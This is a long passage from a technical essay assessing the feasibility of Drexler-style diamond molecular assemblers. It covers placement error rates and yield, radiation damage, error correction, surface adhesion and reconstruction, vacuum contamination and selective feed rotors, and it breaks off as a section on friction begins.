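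The direction in which wrong sites lie matters much less. If the only wrong site is on one side of the target, the halfway figure for 10 N/m drops to about a tenth of the value in the table.

The number of chances for error can matter more. If the wrong reaction is possible during all 5,000 or so of the arm's sways in one operation, an error rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ could rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Estimates this small also depend on the far edge of the bell curve, where a real part may no longer behave like an ideal spring. If a tool softens as it bends, so that a bond-length swing at 10 N/m takes 20% less energy than the formula predicts, errors become 300 times more common. Rintamaki's complaint that Drexler put no numerical bound on the spring approximation therefore matters more for these error estimates than for σ.

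### Competing sites and changing barriers

Even when an atom is close enough to bond, it usually has to cross an energy barrier first, and the barrier changes as the tool moves. Drexler's treatment of placement errors in *Nanosystems* therefore uses energy surfaces that vary with time.

Such a surface has a valley for each place where the atom could end up, whether it stays on the tool, bonds to the target or bonds to a neighbouring site. While the tool is far away, the ridges between the valleys are too high to cross. As the tool comes down, the ridge leading to the target sinks and may disappear. The ridge leading to the neighbour also sinks, but it should stay higher because the atom can't reach the neighbour without bending the arm.

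Heat carries an atom over a barrier of height E roughly 10¹³ × e^(−E/kT) times a second. If the tool stays near the site for a tenth of a microsecond, the atom will probably cross once the barrier to the target has fallen to about 14 kT. At that moment, the odds of the wrong reaction are about e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is how much higher the barrier to the wrong reaction is than the barrier to the target. An error rate of 10⁻⁸ at room temperature requires a difference of about 18 kT, or 0.48 eV. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ requires about 35 kT, or 0.89 eV, which is a quarter of the strength of a carbon–carbon single bond.

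Part of that difference comes from the arm's stiffness and the rest from chemistry. A neighbour with a hydrogen cap may react less readily, which makes misplacement less likely. If a neighbour reacts more readily than the target, the arm has to be stiffer to compensate.

Laboratory tools do make this kind of mistake. Cowie and colleagues found that in 9 of 351 attempts to add a carbon pair, the tool instead pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site. They worked at 4 K, where thermal vibration is small. They suggested that the tool may have flexed sideways, that hydrogen may have tunnelled through the barrier, or that the approach may have been imperfectly controlled. Neither a stiffer arm nor further cooling would reduce tunnelling.

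The tool can also fail to react and leave with its cargo still attached, and how often this happens depends on how much energy the transfer releases. *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005) describes a stiff hydrocarbon tool that holds a carbon pair through strained bonds. When the pair leaves, the electrons left behind spread out over the tool's face instead of forming two reactive sites. The calculated energy release averages more than 0.261 attojoules per pair, or 63 kT at room temperature, and the paper gives a failure rate of about 10⁻²⁴ per operation. This rate doesn't cover misplaced pairs, since a pair might release just as much energy by bonding to the wrong site.

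### How far a diamond-building tool can miss

Quantum-chemistry simulations can replace a guessed threshold with a calculated one. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, Peng and colleagues simulated tools that place carbon pairs on a bare diamond face with parallel troughs running across it. They recalculated the forces from quantum mechanics at every step, which requires a lot of computation. The project used over 100,000 hours of processor time, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*.

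The team compared tools that held the carbon pair with silicon, germanium or tin atoms. The silicon tool worked at 80 K, but its transfer was not controllable at 300 K. The germanium tool worked at both temperatures. The tin tool deposited its pair but came away distorted, with its tin atoms drawn towards the surface. Whether the tool worked at room temperature therefore depended on the element used, and nobody could have predicted this from the stiffness of the arm.

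The team also moved the tool off target to find the largest error it could tolerate.

| Type of error | Pair placed on its own | Pair inserted between two others |
|---|---|---|
| Across the trough | 0.05 nm | 0.10 nm |
| Along the trough | 0.10 nm | 0.03 nm |
| Rotation in the plane of the surface | 30° either way | 10° one way, 22.5° the other |

For a pair on its own, the tool could also roll by up to 32.5° or rock by up to 15°. Angles look easier to control than positions, because heat twists even the arm's thin drive shafts by only about two degrees.

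Positioning error is a problem for Drexler's arm if the tool is equally flexible in the direction with the tightest tolerance. At room temperature, the arm would exceed a 0.05 nm tolerance about 9% of the time with a slender tool and about 0.1% of the time with a braced one. Even with the braced tool, it would exceed a 0.03 nm tolerance about 5% of the time. Reducing that rate to 10⁻⁸ would require a combined stiffness of about 150 N/m for everything from the tool to the workpiece, six times that of the arm alone. Cooling to 77 K would lower the requirement to about 40 N/m, or somewhat more when zero-point motion is included. A designer would do better to find a building order that never inserts a pair into such a narrow gap.

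These tolerances apply to particular tools on one bare surface, so they may not hold for other reactions. Such simulations also cover only picoseconds. A few successful runs at 300 K are good evidence against a fault that occurs most of the time, but not against one that occurs once in a million operations.

### From error rate to yield

Suppose that each operation goes wrong with probability p and that a single error ruins the product. If errors are independent, the chance that N operations all succeed is

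(1 − p)^N

which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. At the 93% success rate that Cowie and colleagues measured for placing a single carbon pair, ten unchecked steps in a row would succeed about half the time. An assembler needs millions of steps. The table takes one operation per atom.

| Error rate per operation | Yield for 2 × 10⁷ operations (Drexler's minimal assembler) | Yield for 1.4 × 10⁹ operations (a solid diamond cube 200 nm wide) |
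|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 in a billion | Effectively zero |
| 10⁻⁷ | 14% | Effectively zero |
| 10⁻⁸ | 82% | Less than 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 25% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.8% | 87% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.999998% | 99.9999% |

Drexler's target error rate of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to the first column of yields. His minimal assembler, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, has about 100 moving parts and 2 × 10⁷ atoms, performs some 200 operations a second, and takes about a day to build something as complex as itself. At this error rate, four copies in five would be free of errors, and its owner could discard the rest. At 10⁻⁶, almost every copy would contain an error.

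A larger assembler needs a lower error rate. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) considered a later design by Merkle with about half a billion atoms and no way to detect its mistakes. Its wall is a single sheet of graphite containing 25 million atoms, and one defect could let in contaminants that destroy the work inside. The machine makes two copies and destroys itself to release them, so the population stops growing if half the copies fail. Phoenix concluded that the error rate must be better than one in 25 million and probably close to one in a billion. The yield formula gives a similar limit, with half the copies surviving at an error rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ and fewer than 1% at 10⁻⁸.

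The assumption that any error is fatal is a little pessimistic, because a misplaced atom deep inside a strut might not change the strut's shape enough to matter. But Phoenix expected that such an error would often make later operations at the same spot fail, so a small mistake could become a large one.

The 10⁻¹⁵ target is for more mature systems. At a million operations a second, an arm with that error rate would make about one mistake every 30 years. Freitas and Merkle connect the figure with the task of making a molecular fragment react with the chosen end of a carbon–carbon double bond at room temperature in a vacuum. The two ends are about 0.134 nm apart. By the simple Boltzmann estimate, a 25 N/m arm achieves 10⁻¹⁵ if errors begin at a displacement of 0.107 nm, four-fifths of the way to the wrong end. If they begin halfway, the error rate is about 10⁻⁶.

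The target is therefore plausible if the wrong end stays unreactive until the tool is nearly on top of it, or if the designer can aim slightly past the right end to keep the wrong one farther away. The threshold would have to be about 0.126 nm for a braced tool, which is almost at the wrong end, and 0.24 nm for a slender one, which is well beyond that end. The arm's stiffness alone is not enough to reach 10⁻¹⁵ for this reaction.

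### Damage from heat and radiation

Even an assembler that never misplaced an atom would eventually break. Heat occasionally concentrates enough energy in one bond to snap it, and according to Ward's World, a single broken bond would typically disable a molecular machine.

Heat almost never breaks a strong bond at room temperature. Freitas and Merkle cite Drexler's estimates that an unstressed carbon–carbon bond in diamond lasts about 10¹² seconds at 700 K and 10⁸⁵ seconds at 300 K. The room-temperature figure appears to be a mistake, because the formula that gives 10¹² seconds at 700 K gives about 10⁴⁵ at 300 K. The correction makes no practical difference, because both room-temperature figures far exceed the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

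Bonds break much sooner at higher temperatures, though. At 700 K a bond lasts 10¹² seconds, but a minimal assembler has about 40 million of them, so one would break after roughly seven hours. (This is pessimistic for the interior of a solid part, where the surrounding atoms would often hold the broken ends together until they rejoined.) Mechanical load also shortens a bond's lifetime, by lowering the barrier to breaking. A load that halves the barrier reduces the lifetime at room temperature from 10⁴⁵ to about 10¹⁶ seconds. That is hundreds of millions of years for one bond, but in a machine with 40 million bonds under the same load, one would break after about a decade.

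Light can also break bonds, but an opaque cover prevents this. According to Ward's World, 0.25 micrometres of aluminium is ample for long-term protection in full sunlight. That thickness is more than twice the length of Drexler's arm, so it makes sense to cover a whole factory rather than each arm.

Ionizing radiation is harder to avoid. Freitas estimates that a well-designed machine of one cubic micrometre has a failure rate of several percent a year, mostly from background radiation. Phoenix used Drexler's upper estimate of 3% a year. At that rate, a machine 200 nm across has a 98% chance of surviving a century, while a block of machinery five micrometres across with no spare parts has a 98% chance of failing within a year. Some kinds of radiation are easy to shield against, but high-energy gamma rays require a great deal of shielding.

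Because of radiation damage, reducing the placement error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ would gain very little. At that rate, a 200 nm diamond cube has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a misplaced atom, and a cube of delicate machinery that size runs a similar risk from radiation in two days. For a minimal assembler with an error rate of 10⁻⁸, misplaced atoms are a far greater risk than radiation. Each copy has an 18% chance of being spoiled by a misplaced atom, while the chance of a radiation hit during the day it takes to build one is less than one in a million.

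### Reducing errors, and what it costs

The most obvious remedy is to make the machine stiffer. Merkle noted in a short online post, *Reliability of nanocomputers* (1991), that making every part twice as big doubles its stiffness. By the Boltzmann formula, doubling the stiffness squares the error rate if the threshold stays the same, so 10⁻⁴ becomes 10⁻⁸. But the larger machine has eight times as many atoms, so it takes eight times as long to build at the same speed, and the tool can't grow with it. Bracing the tool avoids both problems, and a brace that halves the whole machine's σ would turn a 3% error rate into about 10⁻⁶. But the brace puts more material near the build site, where the tool has to fit between existing atoms.

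Cooling reduces errors through the same exponent. Liquid nitrogen only about halves σ, but for Drexler's arm with a slender tool it would reduce the halfway error rate from 3% to about 10⁻⁵, even after allowing for zero-point motion. The machine would need refrigeration, which would also have to remove the heat the machine produces.

**More widely spaced sites.** Moving the nearest wrong site 40% farther away reduces placement errors as much as doubling the stiffness. The spacing between atoms in diamond is fixed, but an assembler can keep hydrogen on every site except the one in use. Cowie and colleagues obtained most of their control this way. The same kind of carbon transfer had produced a wide range of structures on bare silicon, but it mostly produced the intended one on a hydrogen-covered surface with chosen openings.

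Removing and replacing hydrogen adds operations, each of which can fail. If every atom takes three operations instead of one, the minimal assembler's yield at an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per operation falls from 82% to 55%. The order of the steps also matters. Freitas and Merkle (2015), in *Build Sequences for Mechanosynthesis*, sought a patent on using simulated reactions to work out the order.

**More selective tools.** A change in the tool's chemistry can remove a competing reaction. One of the tools that Blue and colleagues used to pull silicon atoms off a surface sometimes left carbon behind instead. They replaced a single germanium atom in the tool with carbon, and the unwanted reaction did not occur in any of 63 trials at 4 K or 100 trials at 77 K. But 163 successes can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2%, and it would take about 300 million trials without a failure to demonstrate a rate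 of 10⁻⁸. An assembler with specialised tools also has to carry more of them and change them more often.

An assembler that can find and fix its mistakes doesn't need such a low error rate per operation. If one operation in 100,000 goes wrong, and inspection and repair fix all but one in a thousand of those errors, the final rate is 10⁻⁸. Living cells proofread their DNA for the same reason. Blue and colleagues removed stray silicon atoms with the same tool motion they used for intended removals, and called this "a preliminary form of error correction". They could do this because they could see the surface with their microscope. A nanoscale arm would need its own sensor and time to use it. Some errors might be impossible to undo, because a misplaced atom may bond too strongly to remove, or later layers may bury it before it is detected. Drexler also discussed fail-stop systems, which halt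 after an error instead of building on top of it.

Phoenix's proposed factory builds 200 nm blocks, joins them into bigger ones, and does most of its checking on the bigger ones. Checking every face of every small block in a 10.5 cm product by touch would mean inspecting 34,000 square metres of surface. Each time the blocks double in width, the total area halves and the number of faces falls to an eighth, so checking later takes less work. The factory also needs to catch only the errors that would stop blocks from fitting together, because the product must tolerate some internal radiation damage anyway.

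Spare machines can take over when others break. If a group needs eight working units and has nine, it fails only when at least two fail. There are 36 possible pairs, so the group's failure probability is about 36q², where q is one unit's failure probability. Phoenix estimated q at 0.00024 a year for a single 200 nm fabricator. A group of nine would then have a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a group of nine such groups about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. He used this arrangement at four successive levels, which increased the mass of the fabricators by about 60%.

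The calculation depends on failures being independent. Phoenix warned that one radiation event might destroy several neighbouring fabricators, in which case the spares would have to be farther apart. Spares also can't help inside a single small assembler, where the loss of one part may stop the whole device. Freitas and Merkle planned to discard their entire assembler after any error, which works only while errors are rare. They expected that, as assemblers grew, the first problems would probably come from the binding sites that take in raw materials. A stiffer arm will not correct the error if one of these sites admits the wrong molecule.

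## Checking whether surfaces stick, rearrange or get contaminated

Calculating an error rate from vibration assumes that every part keeps its designed shape and touches only what it is supposed to touch. Both assumptions get harder to defend as parts shrink, because a larger share of their atoms are near the surface. About one atom in eight million lies within 0.2 nm of a face in a diamond cube one centimetre wide, compared with about half in a cube 2 nm wide. A surface atom has no neighbours on one side to hold it in place, and if it has lost its hydrogen cap, it will react with almost anything that touches it.

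### The pull between two flat surfaces

Even fully capped surfaces attract each other. The electrons in an atom constantly shift about, which makes one side of the atom briefly more negative than the other, and this induces a matching imbalance in nearby atoms. The result is a weak pull called the van der Waals attraction. Between two single atoms it dies away within a fraction of a nanometre, but Giessibl (2003), in *Advances in atomic force microscopy*, pointed out that the pulls of many atoms add up to a force with a much longer reach. For two flat surfaces a distance D apart, the total energy per unit area is

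w = H/(12πD²)

and differentiating this gives the attraction per unit area:

P = H/(6πD³)

The Hamaker constant H depends on the two materials and on whatever fills the gap. For diamond in a vacuum, Freitas gives 340 zeptojoules (3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Immersion in water cuts that by more than half, but a machine that has to run dry can't use this reduction. The cube law also holds in a more careful calculation. *Casimir and van der Waals force between two plates or a sphere* gives a calculated force between aluminium surfaces that falls as the 3.02 power of distance from 0.5 to 2 nm.

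Two diamond faces, each 1 nm square, attract each other with a force of 0.28 nanonewtons (nN) when held 0.4 nm apart, about as close as surfaces get without bonding. This is a pressure of about 2,800 atmospheres. The force is eight trillion times the weight of a diamond cube 1 nm wide. For a centimetre cube with the same gap, the ratio would be ten million times smaller, and roughness reduces it further because ordinary surfaces touch only at a few high spots.

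Freitas worked the same example and got 0.07 nN, a quarter of what the formula gives. He also gave the pressure as 7 atmospheres, a hundred times too low even for his own force. He compared the result with the 1 nN that Drexler allowed for realigning the rods of a mechanical computer. That allowance is about 3.5 times the corrected force, compared with 14 times the force Freitas gave.

*Ultracoherent self-assembled diamond nanomechanics reveals superfluid dynamics* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports adhesion measurements on real diamond. The team etched pairs of parallel beams and let a little liquid condense between them. The liquid drew the beams together, and they stayed stuck after it evaporated. From the length of the stuck section, the team calculated an adhesion energy of 20 to 60 millijoules per square metre. The formula gives 56 at a gap of 0.4 nm. The sides of the beams were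 rough by 0.3 to 0.6 nm, which keeps much of the surface more than 0.4 nm apart, so the match is better than it should be. Atomically smooth parts would probably stick harder. The formula is also very sensitive to the assumed gap. *Interaction of a Contact Resonance of Microspheres with Surface Acoustic Waves* (2013) uses a standard contact distance of 0.165 nm, which for diamond would raise the calculated energy about sixfold.

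### When a part snaps onto its neighbour

A steady pull merely bends the arm, and the controller can correct for that. The trouble is that the pull grows as the gap closes. If the attraction rises faster than the arm's restoring force, nothing stops the part, and it snaps onto its neighbour. Microscopists call this jump-to-contact. To avoid it, an arm that carries a flat face of area A needs a stiffness of

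k_s > HA/(2πD⁴)

at the closest gap it has to hold. For a rounded tip of radius R, the condition is k_s > HR/(3D³).

| Size of the facing diamond surfaces | Attraction at 0.4 nm | Energy to separate them | Stiffness needed to hold a 0.4 nm gap | Gap at which a part held at 25 N/m snaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nm × 1 nm | 0.28 nN | 14 kT | 2 N/m | Doesn't snap |
| 3 nm × 3 nm | 2.5 nN | 120 kT | 19 N/m | Doesn't snap |
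| 10 nm × 10 nm | 28 nN | 1,400 kT | 210 N/m | 0.7 nm |
| 200 nm × 200 nm | 11,000 nN | 550,000 kT | 85,000 N/m | 3 nm |

Drexler's arm, at 25 N/m, can therefore handle single molecules and very small parts. It would lose control of a 10 nm block over the last few tenths of a nanometre, and of one of Phoenix's 200 nm blocks from 3 nm away. These figures are for sideways movement, as the arm is stiffer lengthwise. The snap into contact might be useful to a designer who only wants to join two blocks permanently, provided the block is correctly oriented when it happens. Separating them is harder, because pulling a 10 nm block straight off a surface takes 28 nN, enough to bend the arm by 1.1 nm before the block comes free. Peeling it from one edge would take less force.

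Thin parts can stick to each other even with no arm involved. Freitas calculated that two diamondoid rods 1 nm thick and 10 nm long attract with a force of 1.5 nN when they are 0.4 nm apart. Rods this thin bend so easily that two standing side by side with free ends would lean together if the gap were much less than a nanometre.

Extra stiffness reduces thermal vibration and helps prevent adhesion from making the surfaces jump into contact. The stiffness needed to prevent a jump is proportional to the area of the face, but the amount needed to limit vibration doesn't depend on what the arm is carrying.

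In an atomic force microscope, the jump leaves a gap in the force-distance record. Santos (2026), in *Reconstructing Non-Markovian Forces in Atomic Force Microscopy*, simulated a tip of 10 nm radius on a spring of 4 N/m. The tip jumped from 0.26 nm to 0.09 nm on approach, and on retreat it broke away at 0.165 nm and settled at 0.42 nm. Either a stiffer spring of 20 N/m or a sharper tip of 2.5 nm radius prevented the jumps. The simulated material had a Hamaker constant of only 20 zeptojoules. For diamond at the same distances, the stiffness needed to prevent the jumps would rise from about 15 N/m to about 250 N/m.

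Das, Sreeram and Raychaudhuri (2008), in *A method to quantitatively evaluate Hamaker constant using the jump-into-contact effect*, showed how to calculate H from how far the spring bends during the jump. A stiff enough sensor avoids the jump. *Dramatic pressure-induced slowdown and the soft glassy rheology of water* (2026) describes a sensor of about 40,000 N/m that recorded the attraction without jumping. Feedback can replace some of the stiffness. In *Comparison between Atomic Force Microscopy and Force Feedback Microscopy static force curves* (2013), an actively controlled tip withstood attraction that rose five to ten times more steeply than its spring alone could resist. Feedback on a 100 nm arm would face the same speed problem as any attempt to correct for thermal vibration.

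A simulation that pins a part's mounting in place can miss the jump altogether, because the mounting is then infinitely stiff.

Jones noted that when engineers shrink silicon micromachines, many fail through stiction, a mixture of friction and permanent adhesion. He called it an article of faith among proponents that atomically perfect machines will escape this. Freitas and Merkle replied that the surfaces of today's micromachines are very rough at the molecular scale, and that precisely made ones should slide easily. Their reply is reasonable about sliding, since two surfaces can attract strongly and still move sideways with little resistance, but it is weak on adhesion, which smoothness makes worse. Makers of micromachines deliberately dimple surfaces to reduce sticking, which is hardly possible on a part only a few atoms thick. Bearings, whose surfaces are supposed to touch, are therefore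 in less danger than grippers, clutches and other parts that have to let go.

### What happens without the hydrogen

Van der Waals attraction is much weaker than the covalent bonding that can occur when bare surfaces meet. As a single covalent bond with a stretching stiffness of 400 N/m forms, the attraction between its atoms rises so steeply that an arm would need a stiffness of about 50 N/m to hold them apart. This estimate assumes that the bond follows the Morse curve, a standard approximation for bond energy. Drexler's arm has half that stiffness, so two bare atoms that come within reach will snap together. A tool is designed to form bonds this way, but a bond between the teeth of two gears would jam the machine.

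Pedretti and Righi (2026), in *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces*, simulated how capping affects diamond surfaces. They trained a model on quantum-mechanical calculations and used it to simulate diamond sliding 70 nm across silicon nitride, a hard ceramic, at room temperature. They tested diamond cut at different angles to expose its (100), (110) and (111) faces. Bare faces with the ordinary crystal pattern formed roughly 20 bonds per square nanometre with the ceramic even at 0.1 gigapascals, the lightest load tested. These bonds made the join stronger than the ceramic, so the ceramic sheared internally rather than at the join.

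Faces capped with hydrogen and hydroxyl (OH) groups formed almost no bonds at pressures up to 1 gigapascal. Bonds appeared on the capped (111) face at 10 gigapascals, and at 23 gigapascals all the capped faces had 8 to 11 bonds per square nanometre. Van der Waals attraction at a gap of 0.4 nm presses two diamond faces together with only 0.28 gigapascals, so capped parts at rest should form almost no bonds, if diamond behaves against diamond as it does against this ceramic. A force of 10 nN on a contact 1 nm square produces 10 gigapascals, the pressure at which bonds appeared on the capped (111) face.

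Separating two fully bonded diamond blocks would take about 150 to 200 times as much energy as separating two capped ones, based on the surface energies that Pedretti and Righi quote.

The hydrogen caps are also harder to maintain in a vacuum. In humid air, water molecules split on any bare patch of diamond and cap it again, which is why diamond coatings wear less there than in dry air. Inside a sealed machine, a patch that loses its hydrogen stays bare until a tool replaces the hydrogen. This failure appears as bonds across the gap in a reactive simulation, and as a sudden rise in drag and wear in an experiment.

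### Whether diamond parts keep their shape

Jones's objection about stability applies even to a part that touches nothing. He argued on Soft Machines that designers draw gears and bearings with software that counts a structure as stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. But many of the proposed parts contain strained bonds, and almost all have a great deal of surface. Clean surfaces seldom keep the pattern of the crystal underneath, because the outer atoms spontaneously shift into a different arrangement, a process called surface reconstruction. Jones's strongest example was that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coating of graphite-like carbon.

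The usual counterexample is adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, with hydrogen on every spare bond. It melts at about 270 °C, recrystallises on cooling and shows no sign of turning into graphite. The two examples are compatible because adamantane is capped with hydrogen, while the clusters that grow graphite coats are bare. Neither example is a gear, though, and the structures studied in between vary a good deal in shape, size and surface.

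Pedretti and Righi's simulations include one bare surface that has already rearranged, a version of the (111) face whose outer atoms form chains. At 1 gigapascal it was much less reactive than the other bare faces, forming about 7 bonds per square nanometre. By 10 gigapascals the chains had broken up and it bonded like the rest. A rearranged surface can therefore be usable if the designer knows about it and keeps the load low.

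De Feudis, Yavkin and colleagues (2026), in *Nanoscale graphitization and defect evolution in silicon-vacancy center-containing nanodiamonds*, heated diamond particles about 130 nm wide under pressure and monitored them with X-ray diffraction. Graphite appeared at about 1,800 K under 2 gigapascals and 2,120 K under 4. These temperatures are reassuring for compact pieces of diamond, but the pressure helped to suppress graphite formation, and X-ray diffraction could easily miss a single altered layer. The figure they cite for nanodiamond in an ultra-high vacuum, where the surface may start to turn into graphite at around 900 °C, is more relevant to an assembler and still far above room temperature.

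There is less evidence for strained parts. Huang and colleagues' stuck beams were under a tension of up to 1.3 gigapascals. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments in which nanoscale diamond withstood more than 35 gigapascals, a stretch of about 3%, without breaking. Bending a wall of thickness t around a radius r stretches its outer face by about t/2r. For a wall 1 nm thick, that is about 3% around a bearing 30 nm across, roughly the limit of what has been tested, and 20% around a bearing 5 nm across. Even if a part doesn't fracture, its surface may still rearrange.

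Thin parts can also be unstable. According to *Roles of Nitrogen Substitution and Surface Reconstruction on Stabilizing Non-passivated Single-layer Diamond* (2020), a single layer of diamond made by pressing two sheets of graphene together doesn't hold its structure once the pressure is removed. Capping the layer, preferably on both sides, stabilises it.

For broad flat faces, the calculations in *First-principles calculation study on the stabilities of the (100) and (111) surfaces* (2020) favour one hydrogen atom per surface carbon. Capping with hydrogen doesn't always preserve the crystal's pattern at the surface. In the stable capped form of the (100) face, the surface carbons are still joined in pairs, so a design that leaves them unpaired has the wrong surface structure.

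Older work on small compact particles shows a clear effect of capping. *Controlling the Electronic Properties of Nanodiamonds Via Surface Chemical Functionalization* (2013) reports that experiments and calculations had both found that bare nanodiamonds turn graphitic at the surface and that hydrogen prevents this. *Prediction and measurement of the size-dependent stability of fluorescence in diamond* (2009) compares two model particles with 837 carbon atoms each. The bare one has a diamond core inside a graphite-like shell, while the one capped with 252 hydrogen atoms is diamond throughout.

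So Jones's example is a strong argument against bare parts but a weak one against compact, capped ones. In the comments under his post, he said he expected limits on shape rather than on the number of atoms. His objection is strongest for thin or tightly curved parts, and for any part during construction, when some of its surface must be bare. Laboratory mechanosynthesis doesn't settle the question for diamond, because Blue and colleagues worked on bare silicon and Cowie and colleagues on capped silicon.

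A part doesn't have to be in its most stable form, as long as it changes slowly enough. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. If each surface atom rearranges at a rate of 10¹³ × e^(−E/kT) per second, a machine with a million surface atoms needs a barrier of about 1.6 eV at every one of them to have a fair chance of lasting ten years at room temperature without a rearrangement. Simulating a 10,000-atom surface for ten nanoseconds at that temperature would reveal only rearrangements with barriers below about 0.5 eV, so a part could look stable in the simulation and still fall apart within days. Running the same simulation at 1,500 K would reveal rearrangements with barriers up to about 2.7 eV. This is a much better test, although the heat might also cause changes that would never occur at room temperature.

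Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations on actual machine parts, followed by simulations in which bonds can break and form. Such simulations have become much easier to run. Pedretti and Righi's model covers carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon, and can simulate a million atoms for a million time steps a day on 80 graphics processors. Someone would have to check the model on strained gears before using it for this purpose.

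The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* also lists as open questions whether the small parts usually proposed are stable at all, how strain affects them, and whether moving parts will rearrange when they touch. Another open question is whether a bare (111) face rearranges at room temperature, which is a basic property of the intended building material. A scanning probe microscope could answer that directly by showing whether the spacing of the surface atoms had changed.

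### How long a bare site stays clean

Stray gas molecules attack bare tools and build sites. Gas at pressure P strikes each unit of area

P/√(2πmkT)

times a second, where m is the mass of one molecule. Physicists call a pressure of about 10⁻⁹ torr, roughly a trillionth of an atmosphere, ultra-high vacuum. For water vapour at that pressure and room temperature, the formula gives one hit on each square nanometre every 200 seconds or so. A reactive site that captures anything landing within 0.2 square nanometres would last about 1,000 seconds, which is also the Nanofactory Collaboration's estimate. In water vapour at atmospheric pressure it would last about a nanosecond.

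A thousand seconds is long enough for an experimenter to place a few atoms, but it may not be long enough for an assembler. Drexler's minimal assembler performs about 200 operations a second. If its tool is bare throughout each operation, each operation has about a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of contaminating it, which is 500 times his target error rate of 10⁻⁸. To meet that target, the assembler would need a vacuum of about 2 × 10⁻¹² torr, or a tool that stays bare for a much smaller part of each cycle.

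The Collaboration suggests working inside a very small sealed box. At 10⁻⁹ torr, a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres would contain about 0.3 gas molecules on average, and a box of one cubic micrometre would nearly always be empty. But each leak matters more in a small box. One water molecule loose in a cubic micrometre is equivalent to a pressure of 3 × 10⁻⁵ torr, and it would hit a bare tool within about 30 milliseconds if it didn't stick to something else first. The walls of such a box have around a hundred million surface atoms, any of which might hold a leftover molecule. The Collaboration lists molecules escaping from walls, seals and tool handles among the problems still to be studied.

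A simulation includes contamination only if the modeller adds stray molecules. In the laboratory, the signs of contamination are a tool that stops reacting or a build site that looks different from one image to the next.

### Letting raw material in

A sealed assembler has to admit its raw material while keeping out water and oxygen, which are small, common and reactive. Jones pointed out that most of the trouble in ordinary vacuum equipment comes from the feed-throughs, where something passes between the vacuum and the outside. Living cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but in his view these work only because they are flexible, and they sometimes admit the wrong ones. A calcium pump can let through an occasional sodium ion without harming the cell. Jones asked for a design for a rigid pump that admits one kind of molecule and excludes water and oxygen completely.

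Drexler proposed a sorting rotor, which Freitas describes as a disk with 12 pockets around its rim. Each pocket faces the outside solution, binds a molecule of the right shape, and carries it to the interior, where a rod pushes it out. A rotor would have about 100,000 atoms, including its housing and a share of its drive, and would turn 86,000 times a second to deliver a million molecules per second. No single rotor is selective enough, so Drexler put several in series, aiming to reduce contaminants to less than one part in 10¹⁵.

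Several stages in series can remove nearly all contaminants. If the wanted molecule makes up one part in a billion of the solution and each stage improves its ratio to everything else 10,000-fold, five stages bring contaminants down to about one part in 10¹¹, and a sixth brings them to about one in 10¹⁵. Five would be enough for a minimal assembler. It needs about ten million molecules if each supplies two atoms, so it would have about one chance in ten thousand of taking in a wrong one. A reader of Jones's post suggested aiming for "6 sigma" reliability, an industrial standard of about 3.4 failures per million, but at that rate the assembler would take in more than 30 wrong molecules.

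An improvement of 10,000-fold per stage requires the pocket to hold the right molecule more tightly than any other by about 9 kT. According to Freitas, the van der Waals attraction across one side of a small molecule is only one or two kT, so the pocket would have to fit closely on all sides. The stages also have to fail independently. If all five pockets are identical, a contaminant that fits the first as well as the intended molecule does will pass through the others too. Drexler's scheme allows for different pockets at different stages, and for extra rotors that carry known impurities back out.

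Water is a particular problem because it may enter alongside the right molecule instead of replacing it. Proteins sometimes trap water in their cavities, so Freitas suggests that rotors may need drainage channels. Water could also creep through the gap between the rotor and its housing, however selective the pockets are.

The machine's own waste can also interfere with the pockets. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's warning that used tool handles, which would take up more room than the product itself, have to be pumped out into the surrounding solution. Some might resemble the raw material closely enough to compete with it for the pockets. Drexler proposed altering the part of each handle that a pocket binds before releasing the handle.

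No one has shown that a rigid rotor can do any of this. Jones called the version in *Nanosystems* a rough sketch, and the Nanofactory Collaboration still lists a detailed design, with atom-by-atom simulation of the binding sites and drive, as work to be done. Simulating a pocket in a mixture of raw material, water and oxygen would be a sensible start, but confirming the assumed selectivity by counting mistakes would take far more than 10,000 captures. Calculating each molecule's binding energy and checking for the 9 kT difference would be quicker. To test a finished rotor, an experimenter could leave a bare tool in the sealed chamber while the rotor runs, then check whether the tool can still pull hydrogen off a surface. If the tool stops working much sooner than expected from the chamber's pressure, contaminants are getting in.

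## Estimating friction and heat in moving parts

Like every other fast machine, a sorting rotor that turns 86,000 times a second loses some of the energy driving it as heat. Friction in an engine involves rough surfaces, lubricant and wear. Drexler's machines would run without lubricant on regular surfaces, but sliding would still shake the atoms on both sides of every contact, and that shaking would turn into heat.

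*Investigation of the atomic-scale friction and energy dissipation in diamond* (Harrison, White and colleagues, 1995) simulated two diamond faces sliding across each other and traced the friction to vibration and rotation that the motion set off in the layers of atoms beside the contact. Jones described the same process on Soft Machines as energy leaking from the machine's driving motion into faster, random vibrations. The energy leaks because chemical bonds soften or stiffen as they stretch, which lets energy pass from one vibration to another. If the bonds were ideal springs, each vibration would keep its energy forever.

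A force can oppose motion without being friction. A shaft turning inside a ring of atoms has to climb small energy barriers, but it gets the energy back on the way down, as a cyclist does on a hilly road, and loses only the energy that escapes into random vibration.

### How sliding parts lose energy

Suppose that an atom on one surface slides over a row of bumps on another. The bumps have height U and spacing a, and the atom's own surface holds it with stiffness k. If the bumps are steep, the atom catches in a dip, bends backwards as its surface moves on, and then jumps into the next dip and quivers there until the energy has turned into heat. It catches only if

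U > ka²/2π²

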